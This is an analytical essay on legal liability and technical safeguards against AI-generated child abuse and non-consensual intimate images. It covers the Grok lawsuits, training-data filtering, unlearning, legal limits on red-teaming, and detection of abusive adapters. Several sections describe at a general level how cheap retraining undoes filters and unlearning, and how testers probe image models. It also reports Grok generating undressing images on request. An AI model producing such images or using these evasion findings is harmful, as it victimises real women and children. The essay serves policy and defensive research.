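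Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges in his complaint that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a product that lagged behind its rivals. Both states claim that the companies misled consumers about how well Grok and X protected them.

A deception claim is useful against a company that might invoke Section 230, because it concerns the company's own promises. But it has drawbacks as a way of improving safeguards. It mainly protects consumers who relied on those promises. The Virginia Attorney General describes the suit as one for millions of Virginians with X accounts, a group that does not obviously include a woman who never joined X, even if Grok digitally undressed her. A company can also avoid deceiving people by promising less, without changing its model.

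Oregon's second theory deals with this problem. The state considers it an unconscionable trade practice to offer Grok at all without adequate safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). If a court agrees, even complete honesty about a dangerous generator would not shield a developer from liability.

The maximum penalty per wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. For 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $25 million in Virginia and $250 million in Oregon. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic as a separate violation, and the total isn't yet clear. An injunction might matter more than the penalties, particularly if it specified which safeguards Grok must have.

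The Justice Department sided with xAI in the company's separate challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). State officials may therefore remain the main public enforcers against Grok in the United States.

### Europe

A Dutch court went further than any American one in March 2026, when it ordered a halt to Grok's undressing images and set a penalty of 100,000 euros for each day of non-compliance, or 36.5 million euros a year. Unlike damages, the penalty doesn't depend on how many victims find their pictures and sue, so it gives developers a much more predictable reason to install safeguards. But the daily penalty is the same whether one abusive image gets through or a million. A company that can't stop every image may therefore have little reason to stop most of them, unless the court accepts good safeguards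 as compliance.

The Dutch order also came more than two months after xAI's January restrictions, so it cannot explain them.

Elsewhere in Europe, Ofcom opened proceedings early in the year under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission did so under the Digital Services Act. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees X's handling of Europeans' personal data, opened an inquiry in February. All three looked at whether X had properly assessed or reduced risks connected with Grok. This approach gives developers a reason to test a feature before launch, while a takedown law encourages them to respond quickly afterwards. French prosecutors added Grok's deepfakes to an existing criminal investigation of X and searched the company's Paris offices in February.

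Fines under European data protection law can reach 4% of worldwide turnover, on top of any penalties under the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act. KQED's coverage of the San José case months later described the European regulators' actions as investigations. The EU's new ban on such generators came after the surge and gives regulators a rule aimed at the tool itself.

### Blaming the user

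In July 2026, xAI sued a user over CSAM made with Grok while it was defending lawsuits over Grok and CSAM (Techdirt, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, 2026). X's safety team also publicly blamed users on the day Virginia and Oregon sued, saying they had deliberately got around the safeguards, according to Popular AI. The team said that X and Grok both ban sexual material depicting minors and explicit pictures of real people who haven't consented, and that the company had since strengthened its protections and was working with law enforcement.

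Suing users can deter some of them, and it is easier when they used a closed service, because its records can connect an account to a picture. It is a poor way to compensate victims, because few users could pay for the harm.

The argument that users are to blame could also help xAI in court. American tort law sometimes treats a third person's deliberate crime as a new cause that relieves an earlier, merely careless party of liability, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the carelessness wrongful. A hotel that gives out room keys without checking names can be liable for a burglary, even though the burglar is guilty too. The San José plaintiffs say Grok was like that hotel, since people were publicly asking it to undress women and it complied. To answer them, xAI needs to show that its safeguards were reasonable at the time. The changes it made in January may not help the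 plaintiffs much on this point, because American courts generally don't allow later repairs as proof of earlier negligence or a defective design. The rule is meant to keep companies from putting off repairs for fear of creating evidence against themselves.

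## Removing sexual content from training data and models

Most of the safeguards xAI added to Grok work only because the company runs the model itself. After someone downloads an open-weight model, the safeguards that last are those that change what the model can generate. Developers can do this by removing images from the training data or altering the model's parameters after training.

### CSAM in LAION-5B

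Possessing CSAM is a crime, so developers have a legal reason to screen their training data even if nobody misuses the model. One of the suits against xAI alleges that the company trained on CSAM. The best-documented case involves LAION-5B, a dataset that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image models. LAION, the German nonprofit that compiled it, published about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the public web but didn't store the pictures, which developers downloaded themselves.

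In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) compared hashes of the pictures with databases of known abuse images, used classifiers, and searched for pictures that resembled the matches. According to Gizmodo, one hashing tool flagged 3,226 suspected instances. After outside checks, Thiel counted 1,008 links to CSAM or likely CSAM. The images came from many kinds of sites, including mainstream social media, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

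That is about one link in 5.8 million, but possession laws make no exception for small proportions. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had CSAM unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. Those people hadn't necessarily committed a crime, because possession offences usually require knowing that one has the material. A company that kept its copy after Thiel's study would find it much harder to plead ignorance.

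LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, citing "a zero tolerance policy for illegal content", according to Fortune (2023). Its stated reason was illegality, but it was also facing bad press. LAION says it first heard about the study from Bloomberg, a day before publication.

### Screening billions of pictures

In August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version of its dataset. Its staff compared the dataset with about 16 million hashes from the IWF and a Canadian child-protection group, and removed 2,236 links without having to open any of them. Many were probably dead by then, so fewer than 2,236 may still have led to abuse images.

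Hash matching can't find new pictures, and because LAION used exact hashes, it could also have missed resized copies of known ones. Its hash lists may have been incomplete too. In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a LAION member replying to mattmdjaga doubted that the group had access to all of NCMEC's hashes.

Classifiers can find new pictures, but they miss some and wrongly flag others. LAION had a score from 0 to 1 for how likely each picture was to be sexual, and most of the known CSAM scored above 0.99. It removed about 65 million pictures that scored above 0.95 and whose text also contained suspicious keywords, or roughly 29,000 for every link that matched a hash. A stricter version of the dataset, with a threshold of 0.45, leaves out 176 million. The filters LAION used before first publishing the dataset had missed the links that Thiel found, and LAION concluded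 that filters alone are not reliable enough.

Removing every abuse image from the training data would still not be enough, because image models can combine things that appear only separately in that data. Kale and colleagues trained models on harmless pictures of blond people and of people wearing glasses, with no examples of both together, and the models could still generate blond people in glasses. A model could similarly combine adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children.

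Child-safety groups therefore recommend keeping images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations. But a developer can separate the two kinds of image only if its software reliably recognises at least one of them.

### Stable Diffusion with and without adult content

In November 2022, Stability AI kept images of children and filtered out adult content for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, wrote, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. NSFW ("not safe for work") mostly means sexual material.

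Kamachee and colleagues compared three generations of the model by searching Civitai for sexual images and counting the customised models there with a sexual-content tag.

| Generation | Adult content in training data | Search hits for sexual images | Sexual models | Ratio of sexual to other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (August 2022) | Largely unfiltered | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
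| 2.x (November 2022) | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Not disclosed | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The last column suggests that the filter had a smaller effect than the near-total one implied by the search hits. People mostly ignored 2.x for every purpose. The ratios imply that they made about 76,000 non-sexual models from 1.x and only about 930 from 2.x. Sexual models fell from about a third of all customised models with 1.x to a sixth with 2.x, then rose to two-fifths with SDXL.

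The filter may have caused some of the general lack of interest. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said that people had abandoned 2.0 "because it can not generate any NSFW content". But Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers the model can use. Willison (2022) noted that many old prompting tricks no longer worked. Mostaque said the old encoder recognized many celebrities and artists that the new one did not. That would have made 2.0 worse at producing celebrity deepfakes even without the filter. Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in design or in users' tastes may explain part of the pattern.

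Users were angry about several of these changes. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* lists the removal of most sexual content among their complaints. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* (Meyer, 2022) reported accusations of censorship, and one community project planned to raise money for a model without restrictions.

SDXL came out eight months later, in July 2023. Its technical report doesn't discuss sexual content in the training data, so the evidence that Stability AI stopped filtering comes from how people used the model. If the company did stop, the complaints are a plausible reason. Filtering could have lost it customers and would have reduced its liability little, because none of the laws on image generators covered earlier existed yet.

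### Filtering out children

A developer could instead keep the adult content and remove pictures of children. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best method found 94% of the pictures that showed a child, but it also flagged 35% of those that didn't. In a dataset of billions of pictures, it would miss millions that show children.

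They then trained models from scratch on two datasets, of 2.3 million and 34 million pictures, each with and without the filter. Because generating CSAM would have been illegal, they tested with a child wearing glasses instead, where the glasses stood in for sexual conduct. Human raters judged whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

If each prompt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With the filtered models, a user needed at most 12 prompts for a 95% chance of success, so each prompt worked at least a fifth of the time. Filtering raised the average apparent age of the children in the images from 7 or 8 to about 15, but a 15-year-old is still a child under most CSAM laws.

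Those results come from prompting alone, which is all that most users of a closed model can do. Users of an open-weight model can also retrain it. Retraining on ordinary pictures of children took minutes on a single graphics processor and removed nearly all the extra difficulty. The filter also made no measurable difference when the researchers customised the models to depict a particular child.

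Better detection wouldn't solve this problem. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after an older Stable Diffusion model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character. After a little retraining, the model drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering protects closed models only a little and open-weight models not at all. Their experiment supports the claim about closed models better than the claim about open-weight models. It shows that someone who knows how to retrain a model can undo the filter cheaply, but many people who abuse these tools don't know how. The experiment also used small models and a stand-in much simpler than CSAM, although the researchers expect that larger datasets would make the filter even weaker.

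*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) gives a more hopeful assessment, citing research in which curating the training data made models harder to tamper with. However, that research was on language models, and the paper also says retraining can undo the protection.

Filtering out children also doesn't protect adult victims of NCII. To protect them, the developer would have to remove the sexual content, as Stability AI did. Removing all images of people would deal with both problems, and researchers once trained a model that way. They couldn't get it to draw anyone, so it would be useless for most commercial purposes.

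### Unlearning and resistance to retraining

Unlearning adjusts a finished model's parameters to suppress an ability. It takes much less computation than training again from scratch, but the suppressed ability often comes back quickly. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) measured this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ordinary unlearning cut the model's score for unsafe output from 71 to 8. After 50 steps of retraining on harmful pictures (each step is one small adjustment of the parameters), the score was back to about 40, and after 300 it was about 58. The paper's own method cut the initial score to 3 and slowed the recovery, but the score still passed 40 by step 300.

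In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) tried to make removed content harder to recover through retraining. A model that has stopped drawing something can still hold most of the relevant information in its inner layers, so retraining only has to reconnect it. Their method alternates between two tasks. One trains the model on safe pictures so that it keeps its other abilities. The other trains it to do badly on sexual pictures and pushes its internal signals for them toward random noise.

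They tested the defence on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by retraining the model on sexual pictures and checking it after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. At the last check it still produced noise or failed pictures, though it could still learn harmless subjects. They did not try longer attacks, so it is unknown whether more retraining would defeat the defence. They used only 40 sexual pictures, 20 for the defence and 20 for the attack.

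At the speeds Creţu and colleagues report for two kinds of retraining, 2,500 steps would take only eight minutes to an hour on one graphics processor. An abuser might have to retrain the model for far longer, gather more pictures or try a different method, and nobody knows how much effort that would take. Abdalla and colleagues warn that more sophisticated methods could get around the defence.

An abuser can also choose another model that has no such protection. Kamachee and colleagues reply that small obstacles still matter when many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare the problem to online piracy, citing research in which removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find the files. The comparison is reasonable for a teenager acting alone, but weaker where one skilled person can break the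 protection and share the result with everyone else.

Many of these methods need examples of the content the model should resist. Abdalla and colleagues could use legal pornography, but developers generally can't train on CSAM. Kale and colleagues want methods that don't require the harmful material, and point out that little research has tried to block retraining on the combination of children and sexual content while still allowing retraining on either alone.

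Newer work has improved unlearning against ordinary prompts. In November 2026, *Unlearning at the Starting Line* described a way to search for the random starting points from which a model still draws explicit pictures, and then train against them. Adding this to five existing unlearning methods cut the number of explicit pictures by 17.6% to 90.4%. Those figures don't show how well the models would resist retraining.

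### What ten video developers report

Kamachee and colleagues looked for these safeguards in the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video models. They also wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

| Safeguard | Developers who mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2, one of them only by email |
| Unlearning or resistance to retraining | 0 |
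| Testing for sexual content | 2, one of them only by email |
| Testing after harmful retraining | 0 |
| Gradual release | 0 |
| Ban on NCII in the licence | 5 |

The most common measure is the cheapest and the hardest to enforce. Alibaba describes its filtering in one sentence and does not say how much it removed, and its models' popularity for making sexual videos suggests that the filter was weak. Some developers may do more than they report, and the survey covered only documents in English. But a company that had invested heavily in these safeguards would have an obvious reason to mention them, unless it feared that disclosure would draw criticism.

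### Lawful pictures that disappear

Filtering an open-weight model's training data restricts every user equally, whatever they want to make. LAION's stricter dataset leaves out 176 million pictures to remove most of the sexual ones, and nearly all of the excluded pictures are presumably legal. This filtering restricts adults who want to make sexual pictures of themselves or of invented people, and it may also restrict artists who paint nudes.

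Kale and colleagues give medical imagery of children as an example of material in which the harmless and the sensitive are difficult to separate. A filter that removes images of children's bodies from the training data could leave a model unable to illustrate a rash for a paediatrics textbook.

The losses can also affect subjects unrelated to nudity. In Creţu and colleagues' experiment, one filtered model had trouble drawing playgrounds, because most playground pictures had contained children. The filtered models also drew mothers as older women. Unlearning has similar side effects. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), one method cut the share of test pictures with nudity from 52% to 16%, but the model's score for keeping related, permitted concepts fell from 0.61 to 0.33. Another method preserved those concepts much better but barely reduced nudity.

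Mostaque told critics of 2.0 that they could add sexual content back by retraining the model themselves. He thought adding something to a model was much easier than removing it. This makes filtering a fairly mild restriction for lawful users with some technical skill, but abusers can retrain the model too. Making models resistant to retraining would block both groups, so the better it works, the more it restricts consenting adults.

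### Which laws reward this work

Because possessing CSAM is illegal, developers have a strong reason to check their training data against hashes of known CSAM. The ban doesn't give them a reason to remove legal pornography or to make a model resist retraining, since neither affects whether they possess illegal images.

Laws that depend on a tool's purpose, such as Britain's offence on CSAM generators, give developers of general models little extra reason to remove sexual content from training data. The EU's new ban gives them a stronger reason, but a developer may already be safe from liability if its model can't draw a convincing nude until somebody retrains it. In that case, making the retraining harder would bring little further legal benefit, even though it might prevent more abuse.

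Both kinds of work may help developers under German criminal law, since prosecutors can treat a lack of state-of-the-art safeguards as evidence of intent. It is unclear whether a method that researchers have tested on one old model counts as state of the art. Arkansas's requirement of "reasonable safeguards" is similarly open to interpretation.

In a negligence or product liability case, a victim could cite Stable Diffusion 2.0 as proof that a company could release a filtered model by 2022. The developer could answer that users found that model worse. It could also cite Creţu and colleagues to argue that the abuser would have undone any filter within minutes, so the missing filter didn't cause the harm. That second argument would be stronger if the abuser ran a nudification app, and so probably knew how to retrain a model, than if the abuser was a teenager using the original model.

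Developers' statements provide little evidence that liability for users' images has led to any of these safeguards. Mostaque said he filtered 2.0 to protect children. The Decoder wrote that the company was trying to be "more legally compliant", but those are the reporter's words. Meyer thought it reasonable to assume that fear of lawsuits prompted the changes affecting artists and celebrities, which Mostaque was reluctant to discuss.

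In August 2024, Runway removed an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, days after a researcher asked why it was still there. San Francisco had sued a group of nudification sites earlier that month, and French authorities had charged Telegram's founder, partly over abuse images, the day before the removal. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining. It did not mention the researcher's question or the legal actions. People who had already downloaded the model kept their copies.

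## Testing models for images that are illegal to make

Developers who filter training data or retrain a model to remove content normally test the result by prompting the model for that content, but doing so can be a crime when the content is CSAM.

In red-teaming, testers act like abusers, look for requests that get past a model's safeguards, and tell the engineers what they find. But a tester whose request succeeds has made an abuse image, and *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) states that even a failed attempt to make one is unlawful in the United States and some other countries.

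American law protects some synthetic images of invented children. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, notes that the law doesn't protect others, such as fake pornographic images of teenage girls. A tester can't know in advance which kind a model will produce. The *Anderegg* ruling wouldn't help a company, because it protects only possession at home.

A developer that skips testing to avoid this risk may expose itself to liability in another way. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues count adversarial testing among the safeguards that can protect a German developer from an aiding charge. The recitals to the EU's new ban call for safeguards that "demonstrably" prevent or reduce abusive images, and it is hard to demonstrate that a safeguard works without trying to get past it.

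Kale and colleagues set out who may do what, from a mainly American perspective:

| | Hold CSAM | Use hashes of it | Train on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers | Generally no | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Reporting hotlines, such as NCMEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the police may test a model by generating images, and they may lack the money or expertise to do it.

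### Britain's testing defence

Britain has passed a law to resolve this conflict, but testers can't use it yet. Under the UK government's text of section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, the process has four steps:

1. The Secretary of State, a senior minister, makes regulations that create defences to certain offences. The minister must first consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers.
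2. The minister authorises particular people to test. The regulations can attach conditions and charge fees to recover the government's costs.
3. Those people investigate whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or test whether anyone could use it that way.
4. If they break the conditions, the minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, provided the regulations allow it. The regulations can also make a breach a crime punishable by a fine.

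An investigator with a suspicious adapter would use the third step for its first purpose, and the developer of a general model would use it for its second.

Section 112 lists the offences that the defences can cover. For England and Wales, they include making, sharing and possessing indecent images of children, possessing drawn abuse images, and the new offence on CSAM generators. For images of adults, they include sharing an intimate image without consent, creating a fake one, and asking someone else to create one. The list also covers obscene publications and extreme pornography. Northern Ireland's list has no offence on adult intimate images.

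The offence of making or supplying a nudification tool is not on any of the lists. The gap is fairly small, because that offence doesn't cover possessing a tool, and creating a fake intimate image is on the list for England and Wales. But a tester who retrains a general model to see how easily it becomes a nudification tool is arguably adapting one, and would have no defence under section 111. The minister can add offences to the list by regulations.

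Sections 111 and 112 have been in force since 29 June 2026, but they only give the minister the power to create a defence through regulations, which the minister does not appear to have made. In November, Mai and colleagues, three of whom work at the government's AI Security Institute, wrote that the defence had "yet to be implemented". Once in place, it will only permit testing, and section 111 does not require developers to apply.

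### No exemption in the United States

The United States had no comparable exemption as of November 2026, according to Mai and colleagues. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that a few states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own laws on possessing CSAM. Those exemptions don't protect anyone from federal prosecution.

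There is fairly direct evidence that this discourages testing. Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which Riana Pfefferkorn co-wrote, finds that legal risk is hindering red-teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, told Mithani that his organisation would do more of this research if it knew which parts were legally risky. Thorn has much less reason to make excuses than AI companies, which have an interest in blaming the law for tests they would rather not pay for.

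Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for companies that red-team their models. She also suggests a public "comfort letter" from the Justice Department. In 2022, the department adopted a similar policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. A later administration could withdraw either such a policy or an executive order at any time. Companies could also negotiate private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn thinks this wouldn't work for a whole industry.

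Riana Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings in the *New York Times* on 12 January 2026, during the Grok scandal, according to Stanford HAI's page *Riana Pfefferkorn*. She argued that companies are afraid to test their models because current law does not distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. Grok is a weak example of this problem because most of the pictures showed adults, and xAI could have lawfully tested the image feature on photographs of consenting employees. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* also doubts that xAI would have used legal protection for testing.

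No federal safe-harbour bill appears to be pending. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress see the idea as a favour to big technology companies, which they think deserve punishment. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks the states for a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor", which would not remove the risk of federal liability.

A developer's terms of use may also forbid outside researchers from bypassing its safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a March 2024 open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour for independent AI testing in general.

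### Testing with stand-ins

The Tech Coalition's industry guidance, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, tells companies to imitate real offenders "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". Kale and colleagues find that developers report either testing models using stand-ins for CSAM or avoiding CSAM testing entirely.

One substitute is to test the two concepts separately, by asking the model for a naked adult and then for an ordinary picture of a child. Success at both is a useful warning, since models can combine concepts they learned separately. But the test reveals little about safeguards, because a model that refuses to combine the two gets the same result as a model with no protection. A poor result on one concept also doesn't prove that the model is safe, as Creţu and colleagues' experiment with children in glasses showed.

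That experiment used a harmless combination in place of an illegal one. Mai and colleagues warn that such results may not carry over to CSAM, because a model may represent sexual content differently from glasses and offenders may customise models in ways researchers don't imitate.

In a text-only test, the tester sends abusive requests to the prompt filter and counts the refusals, without running the image model. If the filter refuses 990 out of 1,000 requests, the developer still doesn't know whether the model would have answered the other ten with abuse images, harmless pictures or a blur. Kale and colleagues add that testers' prompts may not resemble those of real offenders. The test is also of little use for an open-weight model, because users can switch the filter off.

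### Checking an adapter without making a picture

Suriyakumar and colleagues developed a method called Gaussian probing, which looks for signs of CSAM training inside the model. Most image generators start from random noise and clean it up step by step until a picture emerges. To check an adapter, the researchers attach it to its base model, feed in noise without a prompt, and record the activations, the numbers passing through certain inner layers, at each step. They never turn the result into a picture. For *m* samples of noise and *T* steps, the adapter's fingerprint is an average:

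fingerprint = (1 / *mT*) × sum of the activations over all samples and steps

A classifier then compares the fingerprint with those of adapters whose content is already known.

The researchers tested the classifier on real CSAM adapters, which stayed with organisations authorised to hold them, and on about 1,000 harmless and adult sexual adapters from Civitai. They repeatedly trained it on part of the collection and tested it on the rest.

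| Base model | CSAM adapters | Detected | Miss rate still plausible | Harmless adapters wrongly flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | Up to 15% | Under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | Up to 8% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | Up to 4% | 4.2% |

The method found every CSAM adapter, but the samples were small. The fourth column gives the highest miss rate at which the method would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect score, assuming the adapters were a random sample. The sample may not have been random, since authorities are more likely to find some adapters than others. Suriyakumar and colleagues say the results show that the groups can be separated in this collection, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

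The classifier also flagged roughly 2–4% of the adult sexual adapters as CSAM. Some of these flags may be correct, because the adapters' makers may have used abuse images.

A classifier with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the adapters it flags. Suppose a site screened 100,000 adapters, of which 100 were made to generate CSAM. A classifier that caught all 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 1,100 flags, and only about one in eleven would be correct. The site's staff couldn't check a flag by generating a picture, because the picture could be illegal to make.

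Gaussian probing also covers less than most developers want to know. It detects whether somebody trained an adapter directly on CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not design it to catch merged models or adapters that are abusive only in combination, and it doesn't measure how often a base model would produce CSAM on request.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to classify an adapter without running the model. The method uses the adapter's file to calculate the main direction in which the adapter pushes the model's internal signals, then classifies the adapter by that direction. It does not need a specialised graphics processor.

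They had no CSAM adapters, so they trained 957 harmless ones on subjects such as birds, textures and faces of different ages. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.993 at telling adapters for children, youths and adults apart, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. Across all seven subjects, their method scored 0.976, slightly below Gaussian probing's 0.986. A detector trained only on the age groups made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects.

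These scores don't show whether the method can recognise an adapter that combines children with sexual content. A detector of child subjects would presumably also flag an adapter for illustrating school textbooks. Mai and colleagues suggest that organisations authorised under section 111 could repeat such experiments on real material to check how far the harmless stand-ins can be trusted.

### Whether to allow more testing

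The main argument for a wider exemption is that abusers already test these models without restraint. Pfefferkorn says safety testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Thorn considers red-teaming one of the most significant precautions a developer can take. Civitai, Meta and Microsoft have committed to principles that include it, but few companies say publicly what testing they do.

Testing might also produce fewer abuse images than expected. If a safeguard works well, most attempts produce nothing illegal. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one request in 1,000 produces an abuse image, a tester needs about 3,000 requests without a success. If the safeguard is poor and one request in 20 succeeds, the first abuse image will appear after about 20 requests on average, and the tester can then stop and send the model back. Measuring a poor safeguard's failure rate precisely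 would require producing many more images.

Even one image may harm somebody, though. Mai and colleagues regard generating a new image as revictimisation in itself. An offender's adapter may depict a real child, in which case a tester who deletes the picture at once has still made another image of that child's abuse. Methods that generate no images are better for such adapters, even if their results are less certain. The objection is weaker for a general model asked to depict an invented child, although the face may still resemble someone in the training data.

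Staff can also suffer trauma from looking at the results. Software could judge most of the images, but someone would still have to check how often it was wrong.

Abusers might also pose as testers. Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to a company's employees and contractors. The British approach is stricter because testers need the government's authorisation first. Neither rule stops an authorised tester from secretly keeping images, so testing would also need conditions such as isolated computers, logs and prompt deletion. Section 111 allows conditions but doesn't specify any.

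Secure computers would also reduce the risk that images leak. Leaked findings are harder to deal with, because a list of successful prompts would help abusers. In ordinary computer security, researchers report a flaw to the software's maker and publish after the maker fixes it. But Mai and colleagues point out that a nudification service profits from the flaw and has no reason to fix it. Africa and colleagues withheld the details of two moderately effective ways to evade their own detector.

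These are good reasons to keep an exemption narrow, but not to prohibit all testing. Kale and colleagues recommend secure evaluation by vetted institutions, so a few specialised laboratories could test models for many developers. That would help small developers that can't afford a secure facility. Outside testing might be slow, because Thorn's engineers already have to wait for outside partners to tell them how well their detection models perform on real CSAM.

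### Choosing safeguards that can be measured

Limits on testing give developers a reason to prefer safeguards they can check with legal images. Suppose a developer can either remove all adult sexual content from the training data or keep it and train the model never to combine it with children. The developer can check the first safeguard by asking the model for images of naked adults. It can't check the second in the same way, because every failure would produce an abuse image. If the developer has to show a regulator that its safeguards work, the first is the safer choice for the developer, even if the second would protect children equally well and restrict lawful users less.

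The law is much less of an obstacle to testing for non-consensual intimate imagery. Volunteers can consent to edits of their own photographs, so the developer of an image editor doesn't need a legal exemption to measure how often it undresses people.

A court would be unlikely to find a developer negligent for not generating CSAM to test its model, because doing so is a crime. It could still ask whether the developer had used lawful alternatives. Once Britain's defence for authorised testing is in operation, a court there might also ask why a large company had never applied for authorisation.

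Even with a testing defence, developers would still have some reasons to avoid testing. Section 111 provides only for defences to criminal offences, so victims and regulators could still use the test results against a developer. If a developer measured a 2% failure rate and released the model anyway, the result would be evidence that it knew about the failures. A rule that made liability depend on knowledge would therefore still favour a competitor that never tested. A rule that treated avoidable ignorance as carelessness would remove that advantage, but it would be fair only if developers had a lawful way to test.

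## Sites that share models, and the payment companies behind them

A developer that has released an open-weight model can't stop people from training adapters that make the model draw naked bodies or a particular woman. But far more people download these adapters than make them, and they mostly use a few websites that could refuse to host the adapters.

The best-known site for customised image models is Civitai, a company in Boise, Idaho, that went online in late 2022. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), its main novelty was to show each model with large sample pictures, so users could see at a glance what it made. Hugging Face is a general library of AI models, most of them unrelated to images. Both companies also let people run models in a browser, without a powerful computer of their own.

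### Counting models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected the records of all 34,439 models on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which had about 14.9 million downloads in total. They also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and found 197 more models of identifiable people on Hugging Face. The two counts add up to the "almost 35,000" that other researchers often quote. About 96% of the likeness models they labelled by hand depicted women.

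The count shows whom the models depict, not what people made with them. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai's rules at the time banned suggestive pictures of real people but did not clearly ban the models themselves, so uploaders had a reason to be discreet and could comply by showing only clothed samples. The count also missed any model whose maker left off the celebrity tag, and it included some people who were not famous, such as a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

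Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reached a similar total by a different method. Of the 221,304 Civitai items it surveyed, 33,804 were flagged as depicting a real person.

Only 2,804 people had uploaded the celebrity models, and one of them had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that sites could reduce the supply by banning the most active uploaders, or by requiring evidence of consent before hosting a model of anyone.

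Civitai also ran a market in which users offered small payments for pictures or models they could not make themselves. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025. About 62% asked for an adapter, which the buyer could reuse. A language model sorted the requests by subject, and a person checked those that seemed to involve real people. That left 323 requests for a real person's likeness, 289 of them for women.

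Only 24 of the 323 requests were openly sexual, but the researchers couldn't see how buyers used what they received. Civitai's notice for requests involving real people allowed only non-sexual images and explained how the person depicted could ask for removal. It appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58%).

### What the law requires of a host

| Place | What the host must do | Whether the rule reaches models |
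|---|---|---|
| UK | Remove a CSAM generator promptly after learning of it | Yes, once the offence is in force |
| EU | Act on reports of illegal content | Only if the model itself is illegal |
| Australia | Adopt policies, reporting tools and measures to deter misuse | Yes, for CSAM and pro-terror material |
| US | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | Probably only the sample pictures |

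Britain's offence on CSAM generators covers supplying them, which could include hosting them. The new section 46B(6) of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 exempts a provider that did not know it was storing a generator and removed it promptly after finding out. This rule alone gives a host little reason to search its own files. Civitai was already searching before the offence existed. Hawkins and colleagues report that, after signing up to voluntary child-safety principles, it blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and removed another five to ten models a month.

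The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar safe harbour, but it can be hard to say when a model is illegal. The EU's ban on nudification applies to AI systems, so someone who reports an adapter may struggle to show that the file breaks the law on its own.

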